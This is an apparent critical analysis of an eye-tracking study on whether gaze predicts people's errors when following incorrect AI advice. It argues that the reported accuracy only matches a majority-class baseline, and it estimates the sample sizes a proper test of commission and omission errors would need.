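| Average result | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
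|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

Both correct and incorrect advice made people more confident. But incorrect advice did not make them less accurate, so it can't have misled many people unless it also prompted others to read more carefully. The 54 participants gave 216 answers after incorrect advice, and about 39 were wrong. People would probably have made some of these mistakes anyway, since they got 22% of the claims wrong without advice.

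People looked more at the evidence, with more fixations and eye movements, when the advice was incorrect. Perhaps they reread the evidence after noticing that the advice didn't fit it. These results are averages over all participants, most of whom answered correctly, so they don't show that those who followed the wrong advice had read less.

The researchers then trained seven kinds of machine-learning model to predict whether each answer would be correct. They tested each model on a person whose data it had not been trained on, and repeated this for every participant. Most models were about 79% accurate, so the researchers conclude that eye movements predict correctness "relatively reliably".

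This conclusion is wrong, or at least unsupported, because about 79% of all answers were correct, so the models only matched the majority-class baseline of always predicting "correct". F1 combines the share of "correct" predictions that were right with the share of correct answers that the model found. The baseline's F1 is 2 × 0.79 / 1.79, or 0.88. Six of the seven gaze models also scored exactly 0.88, so they may have predicted "correct" almost every time.

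The AUCs are more informative. The next table compares models that used only gaze (including pupil size), only personal traits, or both. The traits were demographics, knowledge and experience of AI, and general propensity to trust technology.

| Type of model | AUC, gaze only | AUC, traits only | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
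| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Extra trees | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| AdaBoost | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Neural network | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Adding gaze to traits raised the AUC for two types of model, left it unchanged for two and lowered it for three. The average AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60. A short questionnaire before the experiment predicted errors about as well as an eye tracker did, and using both brought no clear benefit. With only 54 people, however, the experiment could easily have missed a gain in AUC of 0.01 to 0.03.

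These AUCs cover all 12 claims, including those without wrong advice. For incorrect advice alone, where every wrong answer is a commission error, the gaze models had AUCs of 0.46 to 0.61. The highest has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.71, without correcting for its selection as the best of seven. Adding traits did not help here either, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.58.

Sun and colleagues highlight that prediction accuracy was highest for incorrect advice, where the neural network with gaze and traits reached 85%. But participants answered 82% of these claims correctly, so the network was only 3 points above the baseline. With 216 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points.

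Gaze was somewhat better at predicting mental effort and confidence. Across all claims, the gaze models had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.69 for whether mental effort was high or low, and 0.59 to 0.67 for confidence. Gaze could therefore be a misleading warning signal, because people were almost as confident after incorrect advice as after correct advice.

The experiment still doesn't show whether gaze adds anything to self-reported trust and decision time. It measured propensity to trust technology, a general trait, rather than trust in this AI's advice on a particular claim, and it didn't test decision time as a separate predictor. Several of the gaze measures, such as the number of fixations, increase with decision time, so decision time may explain part of the gaze models' modest success. Sun and colleagues could check this with their existing data by predicting errors from confidence and decision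 time, then testing whether adding gaze improves the predictions.

### What a full test would require

A test of commission errors should record whether a person follows the aid when it is wrong. A separate group should judge the same cases without the aid, and their error rate would measure each case's difficulty. The basic model would use that difficulty, trust rated before each decision, and decision time. A second model would add the share of needed source data that the person fixated and the share of decision time spent on it. Researchers would then compare the two models' AUC and log-loss on people whose data were not used to fit them.

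Such a study would need roughly 300 errors and 300 correct rejections to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain in AUC from the earlier example, where gaze has a d of 0.5 and the other predictors have a combined d of 0.8. This assumes that gaze is uncorrelated with the other predictors. With a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 1,000 of each. Sun and colleagues recorded about 39 commission errors, and Manzey and colleagues' two AutoCAMS experiments from 2012 recorded 29 in total.

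A first-failure design would need about 700 people to reach the lower target if 43% of them followed the wrong advice, as in the first of those AutoCAMS experiments. Giving each person ten pieces of wrong advice would reduce this to about 140 people, assuming an error rate of 40% and a correlation of .1 between errors by the same person. Those people would soon learn that the aid is unreliable, so researchers should also check whether the result holds for the first wrong advice each person receives.

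Omission errors need a different test, because an operator who never notices a leak makes no decision to time. Response times exist only for detected events, so including them as a predictor would reveal which events were missed. Gaze would instead have to improve on predictions from trust, workload and time on the task, all measured before the event. The test would compare missed events with similar events that people noticed.
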